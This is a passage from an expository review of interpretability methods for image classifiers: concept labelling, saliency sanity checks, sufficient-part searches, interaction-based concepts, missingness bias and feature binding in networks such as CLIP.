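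"Cross" and "light and cross" have the same score, which would happen if nearly every picture with a highlighted cross also had a highlighted light. In that case, we can't tell from the sample whether the cross matters without the light. The change from stripes to lights is better evidence that the networks differ, because the pictures came from the same collection.

The researchers expected fine-tuning to make networks rely more on backgrounds, and "road" fits this. A second task, with lobsters, great white sharks and a fish called the tench, gave stronger evidence. Grass, trees and human faces appeared among the reported concepts after fine-tuning, since people often photograph a tench in an angler's hands. The researchers say water and plates also appeared after fine-tuning, but their results already list water at 0.60 and white plates at 0.31 before it. They also compared two network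 designs, Inception V3 and VGG16, which shared seven of their top ten concepts.

They compared against ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which needs no human labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes how ACE cuts 50 pictures of a class into segments of three sizes, runs each segment through the network, and groups those with similar activations. ACE then ranks the groups with TCAV, which measures how the class score responds when the activations move in a concept's direction. For basketball, the top-ranked group showed players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

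Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the top groups were enough for recognition. They pasted segments from a class's four top groups at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly. SECA includes no experiment in which the researcher changes the picture and observes the prediction.

ACE leaves a person to work out what each group has in common. For the fine-tuned vehicle network, one group could have been a light-grey car side, sky or road. ACE also cannot report that a concept is absent, or combine parts that are far apart. Balayn and colleagues conclude that SECA gives more informative results, though they interpreted ACE's groups and did the labelling for SECA themselves. When they hired online workers to label the fish pictures instead, 48% of the resulting concepts matched the researchers' concepts,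 and the workers' labels recovered 61% of the researchers' concepts. They attribute much of the gap to wording, such as workers writing "oyster" where the researchers had written "shellfish".

### Whether the highlighted regions matter

Careful labelling will not help if the saliency maps are wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the original network learned. Plain gradients passed both tests, while a popular method called Guided Backprop failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier. Such maps look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to respond to the bird's outline.

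SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that SmoothGrad also passes the random-weights test, but that the randomised network still produces a noisy map of edges. In SECA, people might name the objects they recognise in such outlines.

Later researchers disputed what the tests establish. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight a single centred object because nothing else is in the picture. They put two objects in each picture and made the label depend on only one. Guided Backprop then highlighted that object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns against accepting or rejecting a method on these tests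 alone, partly because they favour noisy maps. The tests are still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing them is only a minimum requirement.

A later experiment bears more directly on SECA. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background identified one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures of other classes and required more than 85% of the predictions to switch. They compared these networks with a second group that did not respond to the cue, and found that saliency methods sometimes indicated that the second group relied on it. In SECA, a falsely highlighted tag would go into the table and get a high V if it was more common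 in one class.

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a network was reliable, with or without explanations. SmoothGrad did not help them detect when a network relied on the cue, even when they knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Either way, a saliency map is better treated as a source of hypotheses, which one can test by adding the cue to other pictures or masking it.

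### What has replaced the human labels

Balayn and colleagues used human annotators because the software of the time was too crude. One program they tried labelled an entire ambulance "bus". Vision-language models can now do much of this work. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues black out everything in a picture except the highlighted area, then ask such a model to describe what remains and score how well it supports the classifier's prediction. On 200 pictures, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.54, compared with 0.71 between the annotators themselves.

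Other systems choose the vocabulary automatically. *CE-FAM* (2025) takes concepts from a vision-language model and finds the matching regions in the classifier's activations. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), Akash, Bhusal and colleagues have a language model propose names for parts and surroundings, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. They use CLIP to locate these concepts in the pictures, then fit them to the activations of the unmodified classifier.

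The closest successor to SECA's table is in Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*. One model writes a caption for each picture, a second extracts the things mentioned, and a clustering step merges synonyms. The system then compares how often each thing appears in the pictures that a vision-language model ranks highest for a query with how often it appears overall. Suppose the captioner mentions smiles in a share α of the pictures that have them and, mistakenly, in a share β of those that don't. Then, on average,

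observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 12. The captioner's errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it as long as α is greater than β. This assumes the error rates are the same in the top-ranked pictures as in the rest, which could be false if the captioner and the ranking model share a bias. The system also checks each thing separately, so it doesn't find conjunctions.

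In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) keep the logical rules but have experts write them. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head, a green thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on those legs. Separately trained detectors estimate which concepts are present, and the system selects the rule that best fits their output and the classifier's label. The researchers state that the selected rule does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

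Automated experiments can get closer to that. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent around a language model. It generates a hypothesis about which attributes matter, tests it by generating or editing pictures, and revises it when the classifier's scores don't match. They tested the agent on ten artificial classifiers with two planted attributes each. It found both attributes in four of the five classifiers that required both, such as a bench detector that responded fully only to wooden benches on a beach. It found both in only one of five classifiers where either attribute was enough.

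The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so a current model might do better. Li and colleagues think the agent stopped searching once it found one attribute that worked. An agent that reports "cross" for ambulances may therefore never have tried a star.

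## Finding which parts suffice by hiding the rest

An agent that stops at the first attribute that works will miss the alternatives, so it makes sense to search for every combination of parts that keeps the classifier's score high. In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) search this way and join the results into a monotone DNF. Their method uses the classifier's scores but not its internals, and it needs pictures in which a person or a segmentation program has outlined and named the objects or parts.

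The method blurs everything in a picture except a chosen set of parts, then compares the new class score with the original one. Let x be the picture, x_S the version in which only the parts in S stay sharp, and f the class score. The set S is sufficient when

f(x_S) ≥ 0.95 × f(x).

A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. Vasu and colleagues soften the boundary between sharp and blurred areas, because a crisp outline could reveal the blurred object.

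### An ambulance in three parts

In an invented example, a picture of an ambulance has three named parts: the van body, the cross and the light. The picture's original score is 10, so a set of parts needs a score of at least 9.5 to suffice.

| Parts left sharp | Ambulance score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | not tested |
| body | 6.0 | no |
| cross | 4.0 | no |
| light | 3.0 | no |
| body, cross | 9.7 | yes |
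| body, light | 8.0 | no |
| cross, light | 9.6 | yes |
| body, cross, light | 10.0 | yes, but not minimal |

The search begins with everything blurred and adds one part at a time. In the first round, all three single parts fail. It then adds a second part to each and finds two pairs that pass. It sets these aside and continues from the pair that failed, body and light. Adding the cross brings the score to 10, but the full set contains smaller sufficient sets, so a final step deletes it. The result is

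(body and cross) or (cross and light).

Three parts have only eight subsets, but 20 parts have about a million. Vasu and colleagues therefore use beam search, keeping only the three highest-scoring sets that fail in each round. A narrow beam can miss answers. With a beam of one, the search above would keep only the body after the first round, never try the cross with the light, and return only "body and cross". They prove that the search finds every minimal set if the beam is wide enough and adding parts never lowers the score.

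The search never checks the fully blurred picture. If blurring leaves enough colour and layout to keep 95% of the score, every single part will pass.

A set of parts can fail the test even when the network still classifies the image as "ambulance". If the cross alone gives "ambulance" a score of 8 and no other class scores above 5, "ambulance" remains the top class, but its score is below the 9.5 threshold. A set can also pass with a score of 9.6 even though the network now classifies the image as "fire engine", which scores 11.

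Even the 95% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Adding 10 to every class's score doesn't change the probabilities, but it turns a drop from 10 to 9, which fails, into a drop from 20 to 19, which passes.

### From single pictures to a formula

The next step combines the minimal sets from all the pictures that the network puts in one class. Finding the shortest list of these sets that covers every picture is computationally intractable in general, so Vasu and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the set covering the most pictures not yet covered.

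Suppose there are ten ambulance pictures. "Body and cross" is a minimal set in six of them, "body and star" in three others, and "cross and light" in the tenth and in four of the first six. The method picks "body and cross" first, for six pictures, and then "body and star", for three more. It picks "cross and light" last, for the one remaining picture, even though that set suffices in half of the ten.

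For bedrooms, the clauses that cover at least 3% of the pictures are these:

| Clause | Share of bedroom pictures |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
| wall | 4% |
| wall and floor and bed | 3% |

In ordinary logic, "bed, or wall and bed" means the same as "bed", because anything with a wall and a bed has a bed. The four longer clauses that contain "wall" would be redundant for the same reason, so the whole formula would shrink to "bed or wall", which is true of nearly every indoor photograph.

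Vasu and colleagues explain that the clauses don't combine in this way because they come from different pictures. "Wall and bed" is on the list because, in a quarter of the bedrooms, the bed alone was not enough. "Bed" and "wall and bed" can't both be minimal in the same picture, so these two clauses describe separate groups of bedrooms. Together with "wall and floor and bed", they account for 54% of the pictures. In another group, at least 9% of the bedrooms, the wall alone or the wall with a sofa kept the score up while any labelled bed was blurred. (These groups can overlap with the first, since one picture can have several minimal sets.)

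The results therefore don't support a single conjunction for "bedroom", but they don't show that the network has six separate rules either. Suppose the network adds up evidence and needs a total of 9.5 to classify a picture as a bedroom. In a picture taken from the foot of the bed, the bed contributes 10, so the minimal set is "bed". In a picture where the bed is half hidden in a corner, the bed contributes 7 and the wall 3, so the minimal set is "wall and bed". One weighted threshold has produced two clauses because the labels record only whether a bed is present, not how much of it is visible.

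The labels hide other differences too. In one of the researchers' examples, "wall and floor" is a clause for both living rooms, where it covers 35% of the pictures, and dining rooms, where it covers 32%. The classifier may tell the two classes apart by how the walls and floors look or by evidence in the blurred remainder of the picture, but the label describes neither.

### How often the rules match the network

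To deal with such overlaps, Vasu and colleagues also build one ordered list of rules for all classes together. A picture gets the class of the first rule that fits it. At each step, the method adds the set that makes the fewest errors on the remaining pictures, and breaks ties by how many pictures each set covers. A last rule gives every leftover picture the most common class.

In their example, the rule "window and table and chair" gives "dining room" and comes before the rule "window and sofa and rug", which gives "living room". A room with all five things is therefore classified as a dining room. The second rule in effect means "window and sofa and rug, but not both table and chair", so the order adds the "not" that a monotone DNF excludes.

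The researchers tested VGG-19, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a set. They used images from the ten largest scene categories in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, and from Pascal-Parts, a collection of objects with labelled parts. The networks averaged about 90% accuracy.

| Measure | Scenes, VGG-19 | Scenes, ViT-B | Object parts, VGG-19 | Object parts, ViT-B |
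|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the rule list matches | 73.5% | 75.7% | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Score left when one set stays sharp | 99.2% | 102.9% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Score left when all the sets are removed | 11.3% | 31.4% | 21.9% | 33.9% |

The second row is high partly because the search selects sets that keep 95% of the score. The last row is more informative. ViT-B kept about a third of its score after the researchers removed every part in the minimal sets, so it must also use something outside those sets.

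Vasu and colleagues say that the list explains about 85% of the network's behaviour. They get this figure by dividing the best result on scenes by the network's accuracy (75.7 / 90 = 84%). The same calculation for the best result on object parts gives 59% (53.5 / 90). The division is also hard to justify, because they describe the measure as agreement with the classifier's decisions. A list that agrees with 75.7% of those decisions leaves about a quarter unexplained, however accurate the classifier is. For object categories, which most proposed decompositions are about, the list disagrees with nearly half of the decisions.

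With 20 clauses, the covering formulas for "street" and "bedroom" account for about 85% of new pictures of those two classes. This is a different measure from the paper's other 85% figure. It doesn't measure how many pictures of other classes the same clauses would fit, and a clause like "wall" fits a great many.

### What two parts add together

A sufficient set also leaves open whether its parts work together or merely add up. Consider two pictures of ambulances with the following scores:

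| Parts visible | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| cross | 1 | 2.5 |
| light | 1 | 2.5 |
| cross and light | 5 | 5 |

In both pictures the only sufficient set is "cross and light". But in the second, each part adds 2.5 whether or not the other is visible. In the first, the parts add 1 each, and showing them together adds a further 3:

5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

This number is the AND-interaction of the two parts. In game theory it is called the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the additional benefit of a set of parts beyond what they contribute individually or in smaller combinations. For a set S of any size,

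I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set, v(T) is the score with only T visible, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Adding the interactions of all the subsets of S gives back the score for S exactly. In the first picture, 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

Applied to the ambulance in three parts, the formula separates the two sufficient pairs. "Cross and light" has an interaction of 9.6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 3.6. For "body and cross" it is only 9.7 − 6 − 4 + 1 = 0.7, so those two parts come close to simply adding up. The interaction of all three parts is

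10 − 9.7 − 8.0 − 9.6 + 6 + 4 + 3 − 1 = −5.3.

It is negative because the score is nearly at its maximum with either sufficient pair, so the third part adds little.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the log odds of "ambulance" are −4 with nothing visible, −2 with either part alone and 0 with both. Each part adds 2, so the interaction is 0. As probabilities, these scores are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of about 0.28. The same network can therefore appear to combine two parts when the score is a probability but not when it is log odds.

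### Are the interactions concepts?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built a large research programme on these interactions. An early paper, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), treats the network as a game whose players are the parts of the input. The group argues that a trained network's score on an input comes from a small number of interactions, which it calls symbolic concepts. In image experiments, the parts are often square patches, so a "concept" need not be anything a person can name.

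The exact sum alone is no evidence for this view. With n parts there are 2ⁿ scores and 2ⁿ interactions, and the formula would decompose a list of random numbers just as exactly. Li and Zhang (2023) raise this worry themselves in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* They argue that real concepts should be few in each input, recur across inputs and networks, and consistently push the score in the same direction.

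In their experiments, an input usually had 20 to 80 interactions of appreciable size. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions typically covered 60% to 80% of the large ones in a category. Two networks trained for the same task shared 50% to 95% of their large interactions, depending on the size cutoff, while randomly chosen sets overlapped by less than 5%. When Li and Zhang gave some training examples random labels, the interactions recurred less often and were less consistent in direction. The decomposition would still have been exact, so these measures partly reflect what the network has learned.

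The description needs more terms when any one of several parts is enough. Suppose the score is 1 if a cross, a star or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the cross and the star is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the "or" becomes three terms: 1 for the cross, 1 for the star and −1 for the pair. An "or" over ten parts becomes 1,023 terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give the example of a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches.

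Newer work in this line of research therefore adds OR-interactions, which contribute when at least one part of a set is visible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that an OR-interaction becomes an AND-interaction if we swap hidden and visible. For example, the score above disappears only when the cross and the star are both hidden.

The scores don't determine how much to assign to each kind of interaction. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which splits each score v into

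v = (0.5v + γ) + (0.5v − γ).

The first bracket goes to the AND-interactions and the second to the OR-interactions. An optimiser then chooses a γ for each masked picture to minimise the sum of the absolute sizes of all the interactions. For the cross and the star, it can replace the three terms with one OR-interaction of 1. The "and" and "or" in the result therefore reflect a preference for short descriptions as well as the network's behaviour.

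Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, report the most recent results. For the image networks, they divided an early layer's activation into 25 blocks, masked the ten with the highest average activation in every combination, and left the other 15 unmasked. Across image, text and 3D networks, the average input had between 10 and 79 sizeable interactions out of as many as 2,048. The 100 largest reproduced the scores of all the masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

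That compression is impressive, but the researchers fitted the interactions to those same masked versions, separately for each input. A harder test is whether the same interactions recur across inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network that detects eyeglasses, using nine named parts of the face, such as the nose and the left eye. A dictionary of 100 of the 1,024 possible interactions covered, on average, 83.0% of the sizeable ones in each face. For motorbikes made of 3D points, the figure was 68.7%.

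Larger conjunctions are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a network on separate halves of a dataset and compared their interactions. The two copies shared more than 70% of the total effect of single parts, but about 33% for sets of six. A long conjunction extracted from one network may therefore be specific to its training set.

The group also proves that the interactions must be few under certain conditions. Ren and colleagues assume that very large sets have no interactions, that the score rises on average as more parts become visible, and that it doesn't collapse when some are hidden. The newest version requires only that the average score rises smoothly. Zhang and colleagues take the generality of these conditions as a sign that symbolic patterns emerge in many kinds of system. But this generality also weakens the case for calling the interactions concepts. If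 any smoothly rising score tends to have few interactions, we learn little about how a network reaches its answer by finding few of them.

Descriptions that don't use "and" can also be short. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores of language models with parity terms, which depend on whether the number of visible parts in a set is odd or even. For the scores 0, 1, 1 and 5, the parity term for the pair is (0 − 1 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 0.75, while the "and" term is 3. Kang and colleagues find that a few parity terms can approximate the scores, even for inputs with about 1,000 parts. So a short description in terms of "and" doesn't prove that the network computes "and".

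They also report that an earlier algorithm based on AND-interactions failed in practice because it amplified noise. An interaction of ten parts combines 1,024 scores. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the interaction's error is √1024 = 32 times as large, or 3.2. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a correction that estimates and removes the noise, which adds another fitted quantity to the result.

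Zhang and colleagues accept that their model is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes and that other representations are possible. The interactions are properties of the network as a whole, not of particular units. They are evidence about a decision rule for one input and its masked versions, but they don't establish that the network combines concepts internally.

### Pictures with holes in them

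Both methods hide parts of an input to see how well the network can classify it from the remaining parts. This works only if the network treats a hidden part as missing, and often it doesn't.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. The network classified a flatworm with random patches missing as a crossword puzzle, and with other patches missing as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. It was responding to the pattern of holes as if it were part of the picture. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the network's new answers were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

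Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for treating any of the usual fill-ins as neutral, even blur. If the blur resembles some other class, the bedroom score falls for reasons unrelated to the bed, and the search returns more parts than the network needs. If the blurred picture still looks like a bedroom, almost any part will seem sufficient. Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that their blurred pictures may be too unlike ordinary ones.

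A vision transformer allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can drop the hidden patches from its input instead of filling them in. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer tested this way usually predicted the same class as before masking, or a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also gives examples of masked pictures that transformers classify correctly when the patches are dropped, but ResNet-50 gets wrong.

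Using a transformer brings this benefit only when the patches are dropped. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant areas, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A search for sufficient sets would reject the tumour as insufficient and add harmless tissue to the rule.

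Retraining the network on pictures with missing patches reduces the problem, as Jain and colleagues found for ResNet, but it produces a different network from the one being studied. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and apply a linear correction to its output scores, which often worked as well as retraining or better. However, they fit the correction so that the masked picture gives the same answer as the full one, even when the mask covers the evidence for that answer, such as a tumour. The correction could therefore make some sets look more sufficient than they are in a test of sufficiency.

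Vasu and colleagues plan to hide objects by painting over them with a generative model instead of blurring them. The pictures would look more natural, but the model may well fill a gap in a bedroom with another bed.

### Scores that fall as parts are added

A monotone DNF assumes that a sufficient set of parts stays sufficient when more parts are added, so if "bed" is sufficient, "bed and sofa" must be too. Vasu and colleagues say that scores typically behave this way, but their results include exceptions. On scenes, ViT-B's average score with only one set of parts sharp was 102.9% of its score for the whole picture. So in some pictures, either the hidden parts had been lowering the score or the blur was raising it. They mention the first possibility, since a strong sign of another class can reduce the score for this one.

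For example, a picture might score 10 in full, 10.4 with only the bed sharp, and 9 with only the bed and a sofa sharp. The bed is sufficient, but the bed and the sofa together are not. The true condition is closer to "bed and not sofa", which a monotone formula can't express. The search might still test the pair, by adding the bed after the sofa had failed alone, but the pair's low score would not remove "bed" from the formula.

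The proofs about interactions allow for such cases. Ren and colleagues note that a newly visible part may be irrelevant or count against the class, so they assume only that the average score rises with the number of visible parts. In tests on three language models, this held for 85% to 90% of sentences. Interactions can also be negative, in which case they lower the score. In one network that recognises motorbikes, the combination of the light and the front wheel usually raised the score, while the combination of the front wheel and two parts of the frame usually lowered it.

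*What is Missing?* (2026) examines networks that use the absence of a concept as evidence. In one experiment, every benign skin sample in the training pictures had a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", and also that no patch means "malignant". Hiding parts of a malignant sample would not reveal the second rule, because there is no patch to hide. Training that discouraged reliance on both the presence and the absence of patches gave the best average accuracy once patches were no longer tied to benign samples.

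### Red, striped and car-shaped

The methods so far work with regions, but many concepts in a decomposition are not regions. Covering the cross on an ambulance removes both its shape and its colour. If the score falls, it may depend on the cross shape, the red colour, or just the strong contrast with the white paint. "Car-shaped" is even harder to isolate, because the shape depends on how the regions fit together.

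Li and Zhang use colour to demonstrate the problem. They recoloured every bird blue and every background red, then trained networks to tell birds from patches of background. These networks had much weaker interactions among groups of patches than networks trained on the original pictures. Each blue patch could count towards "bird" without the others. A list of these contributions would show which patches mattered, but not that they mattered because of their colour.

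Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, try to describe textures and shapes with interactions between pixels. For each pair of pixels, they compute the same difference of four scores as for the cross and the light, with a set number of other pixels also visible, and average it over many choices of those other pixels. Pairs that interact when few others are visible mostly reflect local colours and textures, while pairs that need a moderate number reflect larger patterns, such as the frame of a bicycle.

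To test this, the researchers trained some networks to tell whole bird heads from partial ones, and others only to detect bird heads. The first task requires the complete shape, and the networks trained on it had more interactions that depended on many visible pixels. The measure can therefore indicate how much of a picture a network combines, but not whether it responds to stripes or the colour red.

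To find out whether the red matters, someone has to repaint the cross green without changing its outline. If the ambulance also has a red stripe, even a formula that correctly includes both "red" and "cross" doesn't specify whether the cross itself must be red.

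## Checking that the features belong to the same object

A picture of a red square beside a blue triangle contains something red and a triangle, so it satisfies "red and triangle", but it does not contain a red triangle. The ambulance rule has the same problem. If a plain white van is parked in front of a first-aid tent with a red cross on it, the picture contains a van and a red cross but no ambulance. To exclude this picture, a classifier needs binding, which means representing that several features belong to the same object.

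*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction exact by describing each scene with two codes. The feature code has a 1 for every feature present anywhere in the scene, and the object code has a 1 for every combination of features that is present as an object.

| Scene | Feature code: red, blue, square, triangle | Object code: red square, red triangle, blue square, blue triangle |
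|---|---|---|
| red square, blue triangle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| red triangle, blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. For example, seven different sets of objects share the feature code 1, 1, 1, 1. With three colours and three shapes, 265 sets share the code in which every feature is present.

Adding up separate scores was enough to classify Lovering and Pavlick's figures, because each picture had only one layout, one shape and one type of edge. This fails when a picture contains two objects, for the same reason that no weights could accept a red cross and a blue star while rejecting a red star and a blue cross. If the picture contains a red square and a blue triangle, their scores add up to the same total as those of a red triangle and a blue square, so the two objects present can't both outscore the two absent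 combinations.

### Swapping features between objects

The test for binding is to swap a feature between two objects while keeping the overall set of features fixed. Swapping the colours of the red square and the blue triangle gives a blue square and a red triangle. A classifier for "contains a red triangle" should change its answer, but one that uses only the feature code can't.

That classifier still gets half of the pictures right, because it gives the same answer to both pictures in each pair. Counting the pairs in which both answers are right is more informative. A classifier that ignores binding then scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%.

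*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a careful version of this test with 9,366 pairs of computer-drawn scenes. The swaps change the correct label but preserve the number, size and position of the objects and the totals for each colour and shape. Every scene also contains objects that share the target's colour or its shape, so neither feature alone identifies the target. In a further set of pictures, only the other objects change, so the correct label stays the same. A classifier that changes its answer whenever anything in the scene changes will get these pictures wrong.

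The equivalent test for the ambulance is to move the cross from the van to the tent behind it. Methods that hide parts of a picture don't test whether the cross has to be on the van. They could show that "van and cross" is sufficient in every ambulance picture, even if the network would still output "ambulance" with the cross on the tent. Moving the cross also changes its position and background, so a fair comparison would include a picture in which the cross moves just as far but stays on the van.

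### Visual search and illusory conjunctions

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before anyone tested classifiers for it. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed feature integration theory, which holds that the visual system registers features such as colour and orientation across the whole scene at once, but needs attention to join them into objects, one location at a time.

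Treisman and Gelade's evidence came from visual search. People find a target with a unique feature, such as the only blue letter, about as quickly among many items as among few. A target with a unique combination of features, such as a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, takes longer to find as the number of items grows. In their experiments, search time for these targets grew about twice as fast when the target was absent. We would expect this if people check items one by one and stop when they find the target, on average halfway through.

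Later theories made the division less strict. In Guided Search 6.0, which *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) cites as a contemporary account, a "priority map" directs attention, and the map depends partly on what the person is looking for. Someone searching for a green T can therefore find it by checking mainly the green items.

If attention joins the features, people should sometimes join them wrongly when they can't attend to each object. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982 by briefly showing people coloured letters while they also attended to digits. People sometimes reported a letter in the colour of a different letter, an error called an illusory conjunction. In 1999, Mieke Donk argued that such reports come from confusing one item with another, not from recombining features. William Prinzmetal and colleagues replied in 2001 that confusion could not explain the evidence. Clinical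 cases also suggest that binding features is a separate ability from perceiving them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that people with Balint's syndrome still perceive features but fail to bind them.

One control from this research also applies to classifiers. If someone only misreads colours, their wrong answers should match the colour of another object in the display no more often than chance predicts. More frequent matches suggest a binding error.

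### How far small patches get

A classifier can do well on ordinary photographs with very little information about arrangement. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNets, which score each small patch of a picture separately and average the results:

class score = (1/N) × [g(patch 1) + … + g(patch N)].

Rearranging the patches would not change the average. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures.

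A BagNet can detect a red cross if the whole cross fits in one patch, so it can do some binding. But it can't require two distant parts to be present together. If no patch overlaps both parts, each part adds the same amount to the score whether or not the other is visible, so their AND-interaction is exactly zero. A network can therefore reach a BagNet's accuracy on ImageNet without computing any conjunctions of distant parts.

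In the same year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the test in which one object has the surface of another. Their best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. When ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape about 22% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

Experiments that weaken one cue at a time have since produced conflicting results. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. It also finds that medical networks rely more on colour and remote-sensing networks more on texture. Jiang and colleagues found greater dependence on texture. The disagreement matters less for binding, because both texture and local shape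 can fit into a small patch, so neither result implies that a network checks how the parts of a whole object are arranged.

### Captions with the colours swapped

CLIP is easier to test than a classifier with a fixed list of classes, because a researcher can write labels for any combination of features. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* with computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each picture, CLIP had to choose the correct label from five.

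With one object in the picture, CLIP chose the right label 92% of the time on the main set of test combinations. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, accuracy on the same combinations fell to 31%. Two of the four wrong labels in the two-object test were swaps, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A system that recognised every colour and shape but could not tell which colour went with which shape would rule out the two unrelated labels and guess among the other three, so it would be right 33% of the time. Over 98% of CLIP's mistakes had either the colour or the shape right.

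Training CLIP further on two-object scenes taught it particular combinations but not how to bind new ones. Its accuracy rose to 87% on the training combinations but fell to 0.25% on the test combinations.

These results could mean that CLIP's image network discards the binding information, or that the information is lost when CLIP compares pictures with text. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested both explanations in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They confirmed that CLIP was close to guessing when it had to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They then trained linear probes on the image embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP produces for a picture. Each probe had to name the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in a scene with two objects. The probes were right 96% of the time on scenes with colour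 and shape pairs that were absent from their training.

A probe that knows which two colours are in the scene and guesses between them gets 50%, so the 12% expected from guessing among all eight colours is too low a baseline. Probes on the embeddings of an image network trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects reached 66%. The evidence for binding is therefore the 30 points above this control, still a substantial difference.

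They also tried a search task with many green spheres and red cubes, and sometimes one red sphere. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy among as many as 35 objects, while matching with captions stayed at chance. This is weaker evidence than a swap test because adding the red sphere makes red objects outnumber cubes by one, and a classifier might detect that imbalance without binding color to shape.

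If CLIP's image and text embeddings both encode which features belong to which object, aligning them better should improve accuracy. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text embeddings by a matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. Accuracy on the coloured solids rose from 58% to 95%. On a benchmark of attributes in real photographs, it rose only from 63% to 69%, so misalignment may be a smaller part of the problem there.

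### Why new combinations are hard

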